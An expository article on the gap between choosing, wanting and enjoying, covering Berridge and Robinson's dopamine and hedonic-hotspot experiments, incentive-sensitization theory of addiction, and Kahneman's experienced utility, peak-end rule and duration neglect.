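# Wanting, liking, and the gap between what people choose and what they enjoy

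## What choosing, wanting and enjoying mean, and why they were once treated as one

People mostly want what they enjoy and choose what they want, but not always. Someone can crave a drug that no longer gives much pleasure, or choose the worse of two experiences after trying both. In neuroscience, Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson of the University of Michigan argue that the brain produces the motivation to seek a reward and the pleasure of getting it through partly separate mechanisms, which they call "wanting" and "liking". In economics and psychology, Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues distinguished between the utility that can be inferred from a person's choices and the utility the person then experiences. These differences matter for treating addiction, for economists who judge people's welfare by what they choose, and for software designed to infer what people want from what they do.

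### A bowl of crisps

Suppose a man is watching videos on his phone with a bowl of ten crisps beside him. He means to keep some appetite for dinner. The first few crisps are very good. By the middle of the bowl he hardly tastes them, and the last ones are greasy and faintly unpleasant, but he finishes them anyway.

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, use *experienced utility* for how good or bad an outcome feels while a person lives through it, and *instant utility* for its value at one moment. Zero means the experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. They note that the instant utility of food normally falls to zero or below when someone keeps eating past satiation. *Total utility* is instant utility summed over a whole episode, a rule for which they supply a formal theory. If the ten crisps have the invented scores 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 and −2, and each takes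 equally long to eat, the total utility of the full bowl is 16. It would have been 21 if the man had stopped after the sixth crisp.

His choices suggest the opposite. *Decision utility* is the weight an outcome has in a choice, and an observer infers it from what the person chooses. The man took the tenth crisp when he could have left it, so at that moment the crisp had more decision utility for him than stopping did. *Revealed preference* is the assumption that choices show what a person prefers, which would mean he prefers ten crisps to six. The company behind the video app similarly tracks his *engagement*, meaning behaviour that a platform can count, such as clicks, time spent and return visits. It records forty minutes of viewing whether or not he enjoyed the last twenty.

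He may have gone on eating because he misjudged how much he would enjoy it. *Predicted utility* is how much a person expects to enjoy an outcome, and perhaps he expected the eighth crisp to taste as good as the first. *Remembered utility* is how good or bad a past episode seems in retrospect. It affects the next prediction because, as Berridge and Aldridge (2008) point out in *Decision utility, the brain, and pursuit of hedonic goals*, people generally expect a reward to be about as good as they remember it. If all he recalls next week is that the crisps were nice, he will buy another bag. But he may have reached for the eighth crisp without expecting any enjoyment from it. A mistake of memory or prediction can't explain that choice, which is the kind the neuroscientists' terms are meant to describe.

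"Liking" is the immediate pleasure reaction to a reward as it arrives. Researchers can measure it without words. *'Liking' and 'wanting' food rewards* (Berridge, 2009) describes how sweet tastes make human infants, apes and rats stick out their tongues in a characteristic way, while bitter tastes make them gape. The quotation marks distinguish this reaction from the conscious feeling of liking, which often accompanies it but doesn't have to.

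"Wanting" in quotation marks, or *incentive salience*, is the motivational pull that a reward or its cue exerts. It is often set off by a cue, such as the sight of the bowl, the smell of cooking or just a vivid thought of the food, and the person may not notice. *Cognitive wanting* is desire in the ordinary sense, for a goal that the person can state and has reasons for. It involves an explicit idea of the thing desired, an expectation of liking it and perhaps some notion of how to get it. Berridge holds that "wanting" requires none of these. In his account, "wanting" also depends heavily on signalling by the chemical dopamine in structures beneath the cortex, while cognitive wanting depends more on the cortex.

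The man cognitively wanted to stop and save room for dinner, but he also "wanted" the next crisp. There are therefore at least two correct answers to what he wants, and what he enjoys is a separate question. The answers usually agree, which makes the distinction easy to miss. According to Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, "wanting" ordinarily makes a cognitive desire more urgent and helps turn it into action.

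The two vocabularies match only roughly. Berridge and Aldridge treat "wanting" as a form of decision utility and match "liking" to experienced utility. But decision utility includes everything that influenced the choice, such as cognitive wanting and politeness to the host, so "wanting" is only one part of it. "Liking" also differs from experienced utility because it can occur without conscious feeling, which is what the utilitarian economists cared about most. Read (2024) recalls in *Back to Kahneman* that Francis Edgeworth, who in 1881 imagined an instrument for measuring pleasure, insisted that its readings should match what the person consciously felt.

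### How economists came to read utility from choices

For the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789, utility was pleasure and the absence of pain. He called pleasure and pain "sovereign masters" that show people what they ought to do and also determine what they will do. The same quantity was therefore both the standard of a good choice and the cause of actual choices. In Read's account of this measure, pleasure comes in just-noticeable units, each lasting some minimum time, and the utility of a day or a life is the number of such units in it, with pains subtracted. Bentham listed 14 simple sources of pleasure and 13 of pain, from the senses to piety, and thought that all of them could go on a single scale.

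Comparing pleasures as different as piety and dinner requires a common measure, and Bentham used people's willingness to trade one for another. If a man was indifferent between a pleasure that money brings and some other pleasure, Bentham counted the two as equal. According to Read, the classical utilitarians generally took people's choices as a direct index of the pleasure they would get. The idea that choice and enjoyment agree is therefore older than modern economics. Twentieth-century economists inherited this idea but then dropped its reference to enjoyment.

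Nineteenth-century economic writing kept Bentham's meaning of utility, the experience of pleasure and pain. Economists gradually replaced it with another meaning, the weight of outcomes in decisions. They infer this utility from choices and also use it to explain choices. Kahneman and colleagues report two standard arguments for leaving experience out. One is that nobody can observe or measure a private feeling. The other is that nobody needs to, since rational people who care about pleasure will already choose whatever gives them most of it.

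The claim that rational choosers maximise their pleasure asserts more than the view that feelings can't be measured. An economist who holds only the second view concludes from the man's eating a tenth crisp that he preferred to eat it. No measurement of the man's enjoyment could prove this economist wrong, because he has said nothing about enjoyment. But if the economist adds that people are happier with what they chose, he needs the claim about pleasure, which could turn out to be false.

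Kahneman and colleagues reject both arguments. On measurement, they point to psychophysics, the study of how sensations vary with physical stimuli. Loudness and warmth are as private as pleasure, yet people's reports of them rise steadily with the stimulus, and the curves are much alike from person to person. Reports of the pleasure of drinking sugar solutions and the pain of electric shocks follow the same pattern. Similar curves do not prove that one person's rating of 6 feels like another's, but researchers measure loudness despite the same doubt.

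They counter the claim about rational choosers with an imaginary patient who has profound amnesia and owns two toasters. The right one works normally, but the left one gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he has no preference between them. The toasters have equal decision utility for him but very unequal experienced utility. Hardly anyone is in his position, but the example shows that choices can track enjoyment only if the chooser remembers past enjoyment accurately, forecasts well from that memory, and then acts on the forecast. The argument takes all three conditions for granted. The amnesiac fails the first, and the crisp-eater who expects no pleasure but reaches for a crisp anyway fails the last.

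If people choose what gives them the most pleasure, several predictions follow. Someone who has tried two experiences, and who cares only about how they feel, should repeat the one with the higher total utility. He should never pick an episode that contains all the pain of the alternative plus some more. And he should pursue a reward harder only if he expects to enjoy it more. A defender of the theory can still argue that a person who seems to violate it cares about something besides feelings, as the man with the crisps may hate waste. A fair test therefore needs a situation in which little besides the feeling matters.

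### How dopamine became the carrier of pleasure

Neuroscientists reached a similar assumption through an accident in an experiment on a rat. In the early 1950s, many psychologists explained motivation by drives, which they took to be unpleasant states such as hunger and thirst, and they thought a reward was whatever brought relief. James Olds, then at McGill University in Montreal, let a rat with an electrode in its brain roam an open field and used a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had received the last burst.

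Olds and his colleague Peter Milner then let rats deliver the current to themselves by pressing a lever (Olds and Milner, 1954, *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*). Rats pressed the lever hundreds of times an hour when it delivered current, but showed little interest in it when it didn't. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains that the stimulation had to be rewarding in itself, because the rats got nothing else for pressing and pressed about as readily as rats do for natural rewards. Drive theory had trouble explaining this, since the current relieved no obvious need. Olds later wrote that animals would work to turn on brain stimulation as well as to turn off discomfort, and that many researchers had come to see these regions as the brain's counterparts of the good things in life.

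The title of the 1954 paper mentions only "positive reinforcement". In the strict behaviourist sense, reinforcing a response means making it more frequent, so the term describes how often an animal presses and does not imply that it feels pleasure. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, complain that neuroscientists often infer pleasure without saying so, by using "reinforcement" as a synonym for hedonic impact. The inference is easy to make because both rats and people with electrodes in such regions have pressed thousands of times within a few hours, and it seems that only intense pleasure could keep them at it. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, still credits the 1954 paper with having "brought pleasure into the brain". Treating reinforcement as pleasure repeats Bentham's inference from how hard a creature works for something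 to how good the thing feels.

In the early 1980s the neuroscientist Roy Wise linked this pleasure to dopamine. Stimulating many of the most effective electrode sites activated, directly or indirectly, the mesolimbic dopamine system, a bundle of nerve fibres that runs from the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens and nearby structures in the forebrain. Wise proposed that the dopamine junctions there turn sensory signals into "the hedonic messages we experience as pleasure". His *anhedonia hypothesis* (anhedonia is the inability to feel pleasure) held that drugs that block dopamine receptors take away the pleasure of food, sex and other rewards, and of the cues associated with them.

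Wise's main evidence was a pattern called extinction mimicry. When an experimenter stops rewarding a trained rat, the rat keeps working for a while and gradually gives up. Rats on dopamine blockers gave up in much the same way even though they still received food, as if it had lost its appeal. Berridge and Robinson list other evidence for Wise's view. Food, sex and addictive drugs all activate dopamine systems. Animals on dopamine blockers work less for rewards, and clumsiness doesn't fully explain the drop. Rats that have had nearly all their dopamine neurons destroyed starve beside food, even though they can still walk, chew and swallow.

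This is strong evidence that dopamine matters for reward, but much weaker evidence that it produces pleasure. A rat that has stopped enjoying food will stop working for it, but so will a rat that would still enjoy the food but no longer feels drawn to it. An experimenter cannot distinguish between the two by watching the rat give up. Dopamine is also released during pleasant events, but the release might accompany the pleasure without causing it.

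Few people made this point at the time. The dominant theory in the 1980s was that dopamine produced pleasure, and Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, admit that they believed it too at first. Wise himself later withdrew the claim that blocking dopamine reduces pleasure, but by then the idea had spread in the press. Robinson and Berridge still find traces of it in addiction research from 2016 and later.

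There is also a good theoretical reason to expect motivation and pleasure to share a source. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* presents Edmund Rolls's theory, which starts from the fact that genes have to specify which things are rewards. The same specification can make an animal work for a reward and also produce the emotion when the reward arrives, and one specification is simpler for evolution to produce than two. This explains well why people normally want and like the same things. It does not rule out a separation between wanting and liking, since one specification might still act through two mechanisms, and a drug or an injury could then disturb just one of them.

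Wise's hypothesis was easier to test than the economists' assumption because experimenters can raise or lower dopamine. If dopamine produces pleasure, blocking it should weaken a rat's facial "liking" reactions to sugar and perhaps bring out signs of disgust. That prediction failed when rats with almost no dopamine left went on "liking" sugar as before. The hypothesis also implies that boosting dopamine should strengthen "liking" reactions, and that people on dopamine blockers should rate their food and drugs as less enjoyable. In both rats and people, pursuit and pleasure should rise and fall together.

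The hypothesis also had an odd implication for addiction, visible before these tests. Repeated use of drugs such as cocaine or amphetamine can sensitise the dopamine system, so that the same dose releases more dopamine than before. If dopamine were pleasure, sensitised users would enjoy their drug more and more, and could make do with less of it. Nobody thought this described addiction. Robinson and Berridge suspect this is why early theorists, themselves included, at first dismissed sensitisation as irrelevant to addiction instead of doubting that dopamine was pleasure.

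## Separating wanting from liking in rats, 1989 to 2005

To tell whether a rat without dopamine has lost its pleasure in food or only its interest, an experimenter needs a measure of pleasure that doesn't require the rat to seek food. Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren described one in 1978, the *taste reactivity test*, in which the experimenter puts a liquid directly into the rat's mouth and records how the rat reacts.

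### How the taste reactivity test works

In the version that Berridge and Robinson used, a surgeon fits the rat with a thin tube that enters the mouth beside the upper molars and comes out at the top of the head. Once the rat has recovered, the experimenter connects the tube to a supply line and gives the rat five minutes to settle in a transparent chamber. One millilitre of solution, typically sweet sucrose or bitter quinine, then flows into its mouth over one minute. A mirror under the floor reflects the rat's face into a video camera, and a scorer later watches the tape in slow motion, sometimes frame by frame.

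The scorer counts rhythmic tongue protrusions, sideways tongue protrusions and paw licking as "liking". Gapes, headshakes, chin rubs, face wiping, flailing forelimbs and treading paws count as disgust. Ordinary mouth movements and letting the liquid drip out count as neutral. Some movements come singly and others in long bouts, so to keep the most frequent ones from dominating the score, the scorer counts each gape as one event but also counts a run of tongue protrusions lasting up to two seconds, or up to five seconds of paw licking, as one event.

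Human babies react similarly on the day they are born, before they could have learned to. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, regard the expressions of babies, apes, monkeys, rats and mice as homologous, meaning inherited from a common ancestor. The expressions look less like ours in more distantly related species. Peciña, Cagniard and colleagues (2003), in *Hyperdopaminergic Mutant Mice Have Higher “Wanting” But Not “Liking” for Sweet Rewards*, add that the timing of the movements varies with body size by the same rule across species. Evolution may have kept the reactions because animals benefit from quickly telling sugar from poison.

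Berridge and Robinson say explicitly that the test measures a behavioural reaction and not an experience, so these results do not show that the rat consciously enjoys the sugar. Rats still make the expressions after surgery cuts their brainstem off from the forebrain, and so do babies born without most of the forebrain. In some of these cases, the expressions almost certainly occur without any feeling. The evidence connecting the reactions with pleasure is that they change when human ratings of pleasantness change. Hunger makes sweet things more pleasant to people and increases rats' "liking" reactions to them, while a full stomach does the reverse. A shortage of sodium makes salt more attractive to both. People who fall ill after eating something often come to find its taste unpleasant, and rats start to gape at it.

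As the surgical cases suggest, the brainstem contains the circuits that produce these expressions, but the expressions are not just reflexes. A fixed reflex should respond to the same taste in the same way every time. Intact rats lick their lips at sucrose, but if the experimenter makes them ill after they taste it, they later gape at it instead. Grill and Norgren found that rats with a disconnected forebrain still make the expressions but cannot learn this switch. In an intact rat, therefore, the forebrain influences which expression the brainstem produces.

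Critics have also raised more sophisticated objections to treating a rat's reactions to taste as a measure of "liking". Nader and colleagues proposed that the reactions reflect the sensory quality of the taste, so that a rat made ill by sugar gapes because the sugar now seems bitter. Berridge and Robinson reply that people with such aversions say the food tastes as sweet as before, only unpleasant. This assumes that rats resemble people here, which is plausible but hard to check. Roy Wise, who had proposed that dopamine carries pleasure, objected that the test measures only a readiness to swallow or reject. The evidence against this is stronger, because rats' reactions to a taste do not always match their willingness to consume it. A rat that has drunk a tenth of its body weight in sweet liquid refuses any more, yet it does not show disgust. After damage to a part of the amygdala, rats short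 of sodium no longer drink extra salt water, although their faces still show the usual increase in "liking" for it.

### Rats with almost no dopamine

In 1989, Berridge, Venier and Robinson used the test on rats whose dopamine neurons they had damaged with a toxin, 6-hydroxydopamine. They injected it into the substantia nigra, a midbrain area that sends dopamine fibres to the forebrain. The rats stopped eating and drinking but reacted normally to sweet, sour and bitter tastes. According to Robinson and Berridge, who had expected the loss of dopamine to suppress "liking", this result first led them to suggest that dopamine was necessary for "wanting" rewards but not for "liking" them.

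Berridge and Robinson listed several gaps in the 1989 experiment when they returned to the question in 1998. The rats had lost an average of only 85 per cent of their dopamine, and some researchers believed that the full effects appear only above 90 or 95 per cent. Nobody had measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, and much of the dopamine there comes from a part of the midbrain that the injection would have spared. The experiment had tested the rats' reactions only to tastes that were new to them. The psychologist Jane Stewart pointed out that the lesion might have disconnected the forebrain from the face. If so, the forebrain could have stopped generating any pleasure from food while the brainstem kept producing the same facial expressions.

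For the new study they injected the toxin at a point where the fibres from both midbrain areas run close together. Twenty-eight rats received it and ten received the same fluid without the toxin. The experimenters fed the lesioned rats through a stomach tube, with a mixture based on condensed milk, and dropped every rat that began to eat by itself. This selection makes sense, since the question was whether "liking" survives when "wanting" is gone. Twelve rats refused all food throughout the first series of tests, which ended 17 days after surgery. Measurements of their brains afterwards showed how much dopamine they had lost from the accumbens and from the neostriatum, the larger part of the striatum:

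| Lesioned rats | Loss in the neostriatum | Loss in the nucleus accumbens |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 90% | 74% |
| The 8 with neostriatal losses above 98% | 98.8% | 85.0% |
| The 3 of these with losses above 99% in both regions | 99.8% | 99.0% |

Robinson and Berridge later summarised the losses as 98 to 99 per cent in both regions, but only the three rats in the bottom row had losses that large.

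The first test used quinine and two strengths of sucrose. Lesioned rats made about as many "liking" reactions to sucrose as the control rats, and both groups made more to the stronger solution. The eight badly depleted rats averaged 5.9 reactions against 3.3 for the controls, though the three most depleted did not show this excess. Those three showed slightly more disgust than the controls at the weak sucrose, but none at the strong. All the rats gaped at the quinine to a similar extent.

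To test Stewart's suggestion, the experimenters gave eight lesioned rats and seven controls a sweet mixture they had never tasted, then immediately injected them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. They did this three times, two days apart. When the rats were given the mixture a fourth time, both groups showed much less "liking" and much more disgust. Rats with a disconnected forebrain can't learn this, so the forebrain still influenced the lesioned rats' facial reactions. The lesioned rats could also learn a new dislike, which counts against the rival idea that dopamine's main function is to attach new values to rewards. The experiment did not show whether such rats can also learn a new "like".

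A third test checked whether "liking" could still increase. Diazepam, a sedative that acts on a different chemical system, makes normal rats eat more and react more positively to sugar. It had the same effect on the expressions of seven lesioned rats as on those of five controls. In the three rats with the greatest losses, the average number of "liking" reactions rose from about 4.7 to 14.3, but with so few animals the increase was not statistically significant.

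Three rats are too few to rule out a modest drop in pleasure. But if dopamine were the source of pleasure, losing 99 per cent of it should have produced a very large drop, and none of the three tests showed anything close to that. Studies of drugs that block dopamine receptors also suggest that dopamine is not the source of pleasure. Linda Parker and colleagues had reported that one such drug, pimozide, gradually made rats' reactions less positive when the taste lasted more than a few minutes. When they re-examined the question with Berridge's group, the main evidence for lost pleasure did not replicate. The results show that "liking" can continue without dopamine, although Berridge and Robinson acknowledge that dopamine may still play some supporting part in pleasure.

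It is less clear what the rats had lost. They were not paralysed, because rats with such lesions groom themselves at least as often as others, with paw and tongue movements much like those of eating. A subtler problem with starting movements is harder to rule out. In one experiment, rat pups given dopamine blockers swallowed as much sugar solution as usual when it flowed into their mouths, but took less when they lay in it and had to lower their heads to lap. Berridge and Robinson interpret this as a failure of "wanting", which they think has to recur before each new bout of licking. The result also fits the view that dopamine mainly helps animals start actions.

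Other researchers have studied mice with a genetic change that prevents them from making dopamine. These mice starve to death beside food that they should find delicious, according to *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning*. In *Reward without Dopamine*, Cannon and Palmiter (2003) counted the licks of these mice to see whether they preferred sucrose, and concluded that reward is possible without dopamine. This is useful support from outside the Michigan laboratory, although licking is partly a measure of pursuit.

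### Raising dopamine instead

If dopamine produces "wanting" and not "liking", more of it should make animals pursue a reward harder without enjoying it more. An early hint came from passing current through the kind of electrode James Olds had made famous. Current in the lateral hypothalamus, deep in the brain, is rewarding to rats and also makes many of them eat voraciously. In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tested the obvious explanation, that the current made food taste better, by running the taste reactivity test with the current on. "Liking" reactions did not increase, and if anything the rats showed more disgust at the food the current drove them to eat. However, the current excites many systems besides dopamine, so the experiment could not isolate dopamine's role.

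Wyvell and Berridge (2000), in *Intra-Accumbens Amphetamine Increases the Conditioned Incentive Salience of Sucrose Reward*, used a more precise method. They injected amphetamine, which raises dopamine, into the shell, or outer part, of the nucleus accumbens. Before the injections, the rats learned that pressing one of two levers delivered sucrose pellets. In separate sessions, with the levers locked, a light came on for 30 seconds and three free pellets followed. After 50 of these pairings, the rats received either amphetamine or a dummy injection and returned to the unlocked levers. No pellets came during this test, so the pleasure of eating could not affect how hard the rats worked. The light went on every few minutes, whatever the rats were doing.

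The light made the rats press the sucrose lever more, even without the drug. Amphetamine greatly magnified this effect, especially at larger doses. Pressing during the light rose to nearly 400 per cent of its no-light baseline, then fell back to about the level after a dummy injection once the light went off. Amphetamine did not have this effect in control rats that had received the light and the pellets at unrelated times. It also didn't make the trained rats press the useless lever more during the light. Since the light was inside the sucrose lever, the rats might just have been drawn towards something bright. Wyvell and Berridge therefore trained another group with a sound from a loudspeaker on the wall, and amphetamine again more than doubled pressing while the sound was on.

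They gave the same doses to 11 other rats before a taste reactivity test. The solution mixed sucrose with quinine to provoke some "liking" and some disgust, so that either could rise or fall. "Liking" did not rise at any dose and tended to fall. Disgust rose slightly, mainly because of extra headshakes at the middle dose. The comparison is imperfect because different rats pressed the levers and tasted the solution, and the solution was less pleasant than a sucrose pellet. Still, the test found no evidence that the doses that sharply increased pursuit also increased pleasure.

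Peciña and colleagues used a genetic mutation to raise dopamine permanently in mice. The mutants had a tenth of the normal amount of the dopamine transporter, a protein that clears dopamine away after its release, which left them with 70 per cent more dopamine outside their cells. With food always available, they ate 21 per cent more than ordinary mice and weighed about 6 per cent more. In the main experiment, mice ran down an alley to a piece of sweet breakfast cereal. The mutants set off sooner and took a more direct path. During training, they paused 1.3 times per trial, compared with 15.2 for ordinary mice, and turned back 2.5 times, compared with 12.5. Excluding pauses and detours, the two groups moved at the same speed.

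When the mice drank sucrose from a dish, the experimenters scored their facial reactions for five seconds after each bout of drinking. The mutants showed no more "liking" than ordinary mice at any of three concentrations, which spanned a hundredfold range. The mouse study agrees with the amphetamine experiment but is weaker evidence about "wanting". The ordinary mice caught up after a few more training sessions, so the mutants may have done better partly because they learned the task faster, and the paper concludes that extra dopamine helped both learning and "wanting". The mutants had also lived with high dopamine since before birth, which gave their brains time to adjust. Wyvell and Berridge avoided both problems by giving rats amphetamine only after they had finished learning.

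### The opioid hotspots, where "liking" and "wanting" rise together

The taste reactivity test can detect increases in "liking", so the lack of an increase after amphetamine is better evidence that dopamine doesn't cause one. Morphine, injected at much the same place in the accumbens as Wyvell and Berridge's amphetamine, makes rats react more positively to sugar. Researchers could therefore map where in the brain such injections increase "liking" by varying the injection site and counting tongue protrusions.

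*Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) places the first *hedonic hotspot* in the front upper quarter of the medial shell of the accumbens. The hotspot is about one cubic millimetre, which is 30 per cent of the medial shell and less than a tenth of the whole accumbens. Injecting it with DAMGO, a drug that activates the same type of opioid receptor as morphine, doubles or triples the number of "liking" reactions to sucrose. A second hotspot, where DAMGO doubles "liking", lies in the rear half of the ventral pallidum, a structure that receives much of the accumbens's output. Anandamide, a non-opioid brain chemical that resembles the active ingredient of cannabis, more than doubles "liking" when injected into a part of the accumbens that overlaps the opioid hotspot.

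The same DAMGO injections also double how much the rats eat. But DAMGO increases eating just as much at almost every other site in the accumbens, where it does not increase "liking". Towards the rear of the medial shell is a *coldspot*, where the drug makes rats eat more while reducing their "liking" reactions to sugar (by about half, according to Berridge and Kringelbach). These results count against the explanation Bentham would have given, that the rats eat more because the food tastes better.

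So the hotspot sits inside a much larger zone where opioids increase "wanting", but within that zone only injections into the hotspot also increase "liking". Extra pleasure is not needed to explain the extra eating, though it may well contribute when the injection is in the hotspot. A further experiment reported by Berridge and colleagues supports this. The two hotspots seem to depend on each other, since blocking opioid receptors in one can stop an injection in the other from increasing "liking". But when experimenters stimulated the accumbens hotspot and blocked the one in the pallidum, the rats still ate more, even though the injection no longer increased "liking".

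The separation between "wanting" and "liking" is therefore real but lopsided. Destroying dopamine neurons can remove "wanting" and leave "liking" intact. Amphetamine, or opioids outside the hotspots, can raise "wanting" alone. But opioids that raised "liking" in either hotspot also raised "wanting", and ordinary hunger increases both. Berridge and colleagues note that "wanting" has more chemical triggers than "liking", spread over a larger part of the brain, and suggest that this may be why animals come to "want" things out of proportion to how much they "like" them.

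The maps rely on eating as the measure of "wanting", which is cruder than pressing a lever that delivers no pellets. They also cover only the pleasure of taste. Berridge and Kringelbach argue that the findings may extend further, because brain scans of people show that food, sex, drugs, music and friendship activate overlapping regions. They admit that a scan can't establish whether an active region causes the pleasure or responds to it.

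### Incentive-sensitization theory

Robinson and Berridge had already applied the distinction to addiction in 1993, before most of these experiments. In the twentieth century the usual explanation of addiction was that people start taking drugs for pleasure and carry on to escape the misery of withdrawal. But people become addicted to nicotine, which gives little pleasure, and to cocaine, which causes only weak withdrawal. Many also relapse months after withdrawal has ended. Robinson and Berridge's *incentive-sensitization theory* explains these cases with an argument from three premises:

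1. Repeated, intermittent use of addictive drugs sensitises the mesolimbic dopamine system in vulnerable people, so that the drug causes a larger release of dopamine than it did at first.
2. This sensitisation lasts long after the person stops taking the drug.
3. Mesolimbic dopamine produces "wanting" for rewards, especially when a cue sets it off, and does not produce the pleasure of getting them.

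A vulnerable user will therefore "want" the drug more and more when reminded of it, and this heightened wanting will persist after he quits. His enjoyment of the drug may rise, stay the same or decline. The third premise makes sensitisation relevant to addiction, a connection that researchers had not seen while they thought dopamine produced pleasure.

The premises do not yet explain why the user "wants" drugs in particular, since dopamine is also involved in the pursuit of food and sex. Robinson and Berridge attribute this to association. The drug repeatedly activates the sensitised system in the presence of certain people, places and equipment, so "wanting" becomes attached to these and to the drug. They claim that the system overreacts to drug cues, and even to vivid thoughts of the drug, not that it is always overactive. This overreaction causes bursts of desire, which stress or excitement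 can strengthen. Such a burst can overtake someone whose cognitive wanting is entirely to stay off the drug.

The theory was meant only for drug users who feel intense urges despite terrible consequences and a sincere wish to stop. Robinson and Berridge cite estimates that 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted, and that under 4 per cent of those prescribed opioids for pain develop a problem with them. Susceptibility to sensitisation varies with genes, sex, hormones and past stress. Plenty of people take drugs for company, for pleasure or to dull distress, and many of those who abuse drugs in their twenties later stop without help.

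The evidence for the premises was uneven in 1993. Sensitisation was well established in animals, but mostly as an effect on movement. Rats given the same dose of amphetamine repeatedly ran about more and more. Sceptics could dismiss this as irrelevant to addiction, although other studies had found increased dopamine release in brain slices and in living animals. For the third premise, Robinson and Berridge had the 1989 lesions, early work with dopamine blockers and the electrode study. The more thorough lesions, the amphetamine injections and the experiments on sensitised rats came later. Berridge and colleagues report that repeated drug exposure made reward cues trigger more pursuit without increasing "liking", much as an amphetamine injection in the accumbens did, but the effect lasted far longer.

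The weakest step in the argument is from sugar to drugs. A rat's tongue movements show how much it "likes" a taste, but not how much it enjoys cocaine. People describe cocaine and similar drugs, which raise dopamine, as euphoric, and Berridge and Robinson listed this euphoria among the phenomena that might not fit their account. Testing the third premise for drugs requires subjects who can rate the pleasure of a dose while researchers lower their dopamine, so the experimenters had to study people.

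## Kahneman's studies of choice and enjoyment, 1992 to 2006

Unlike rats, people can report how an experience feels while it is happening. From the early 1990s, Daniel Kahneman and his collaborators collected such reports during films, medical procedures and immersion in cold water, and compared them with what people later remembered and chose. They found that the length of an episode has little effect on how people remember it, and that many people will choose to repeat the more painful of two episodes. Calling that choice a mistake requires some way of adding up how an episode felt from moment to moment.

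### Adding up the moments

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) use a course of painful daily injections to explain how suffering adds up. Nine injections are worse than seven by the pain of two injections, so the suffering of the whole course is the sum of the pain from each injection. Most experiences don't come in countable units, but in 1997 Kahneman and colleagues extended the idea to continuous experience by setting out a few conditions that any sensible total should meet.

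They describe an episode by its *utility profile*, a curve f(t) that gives the instant utility at each moment t, with zero as neutral. Writing f & g for an episode f followed directly by an episode g, and U for total utility, their three axioms are:

1. Adding neutral time changes nothing. If instant utility stays at zero throughout n, then U(f & n) = U(n & f) = U(f).
2. Raising instant utility never lowers the total. If f and g are equally long and f(t) ≥ g(t) at every moment, then U(f) ≥ U(g).
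3. Improving a part improves the whole. If U(f) > U(g), then U(f & h) > U(g & h) and U(h & f) > U(h & g).

Given a technical condition of continuity, these axioms hold exactly when total utility ranks episodes by the integral

∫ v(f(t)) dt

taken over the length of the episode, where v is a function that never decreases and has v(0) = 0.

The integral can be derived by starting with an experience made up of three equally long periods, with constant instant utilities x₁, x₂ and x₃. Under the third axiom, whether one version of a period is better than another does not depend on what comes before or after it. A theorem that the economist W. M. Gorman published in 1968 then implies that the total utility is a sum V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + V₃(x₃), with a separate function for each period. The first axiom makes the three functions identical, because a period at level x has the same total utility whether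 two neutral periods come before it, after it or on either side. The second axiom ensures that the function never falls as x rises. The same argument works with more periods, and as they get shorter the sum approaches the integral.

The function v is needed because ratings may show only the order of feelings. If a patient rates one moment of pain 8 and another 4, the first was worse, but not necessarily twice as bad. The axioms guarantee that some rescaling of the ratings will make them add up properly, but they don't specify which one. A fourth axiom makes rescaling unnecessary by requiring that the ranking of two profiles stay the same when instant utility in both rises by the same amount for the same length of time. Total utility is then ∫ f(t) dt, the area under the curve. The totals for the bowl of crisps relied on this stronger assumption, since they treated a drop from 6 to 5 as equal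 to a drop from 1 to 0.

In both versions, the total depends only on how long a person spends at each level of instant utility, not on the order of those levels. The order of activities can still affect the total, because how much people enjoy an activity often depends on what came before. A strenuous walk is more attractive after a morning at the computer than after a morning of tennis. Kahneman and colleagues account for this by having the profile record feelings rather than activities. If tennis makes the walk less pleasant, the ratings during the walk will already be lower. The ratings must therefore capture all such effects, including any pleasure people take in seeing things improve. The theory also gives an hour of pleasure the same weight whenever it occurs. Kahneman and colleagues apply it only where a separate value judgement makes experience the relevant standard, a restriction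 that critics later examined.

Testing whether people choose well requires only a small part of the full theory. Suppose an experimenter adds half a minute of mild discomfort to the end of a painful episode. Adding neutral time instead would leave the total utility unchanged (the first axiom), and replacing neutral time with discomfort can't increase it (the second). The longer episode therefore cannot have the higher total utility, whatever the shape of v. This principle is called *temporal monotonicity*. Someone who cares only about how the two episodes feel but prefers the longer one violates it.

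### What people remember of an episode

Fredrickson and Kahneman showed people sixteen short, plotless films. Half were pleasant, such as views of a coral reef, and half were unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each film had a short version of about 45 seconds and a long version of about two minutes, and each viewer saw some films short and others long. Viewers moved a sliding knob while they watched to show how good or bad they felt, and afterwards rated their overall pleasure or discomfort.

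Kahneman and colleagues report that the average of a viewer's most intense rating and final rating predicted the overall rating well, with mean correlations of 0.77 for the pleasant films and 0.69 for the unpleasant ones. This finding is the *peak-end rule*, which predicts remembered utility from the average of the most intense moment and the end. After allowing for this average, the correlations between the film's length and the overall rating were only 0.06 and −0.02. *Duration neglect* is the finding that the length of an episode has little or no independent effect on how people remember it.

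Viewers may have taken "overall" to mean the most extreme feeling they had, so in a second experiment the researchers asked for advice on compiling a videotape for future participants. For the unpleasant tape, viewers ranked the clips to minimise the total unpleasantness for most people who would see it. The length of the clips had no effect on the rankings, even though two minutes of an amputation should count for more than 45 seconds of it.

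In 1996 the physician Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same pattern in 154 patients having a colonoscopy and 133 having kidney stones broken up by shock waves. The colonoscopy patients, at a Toronto hospital, reported their discomfort every 60 seconds. Their procedures lasted 23 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 13 minutes. Kahneman and colleagues report that the patients' later ratings of total pain correlated 0.67 with the peak-end average and 0.03 with duration.

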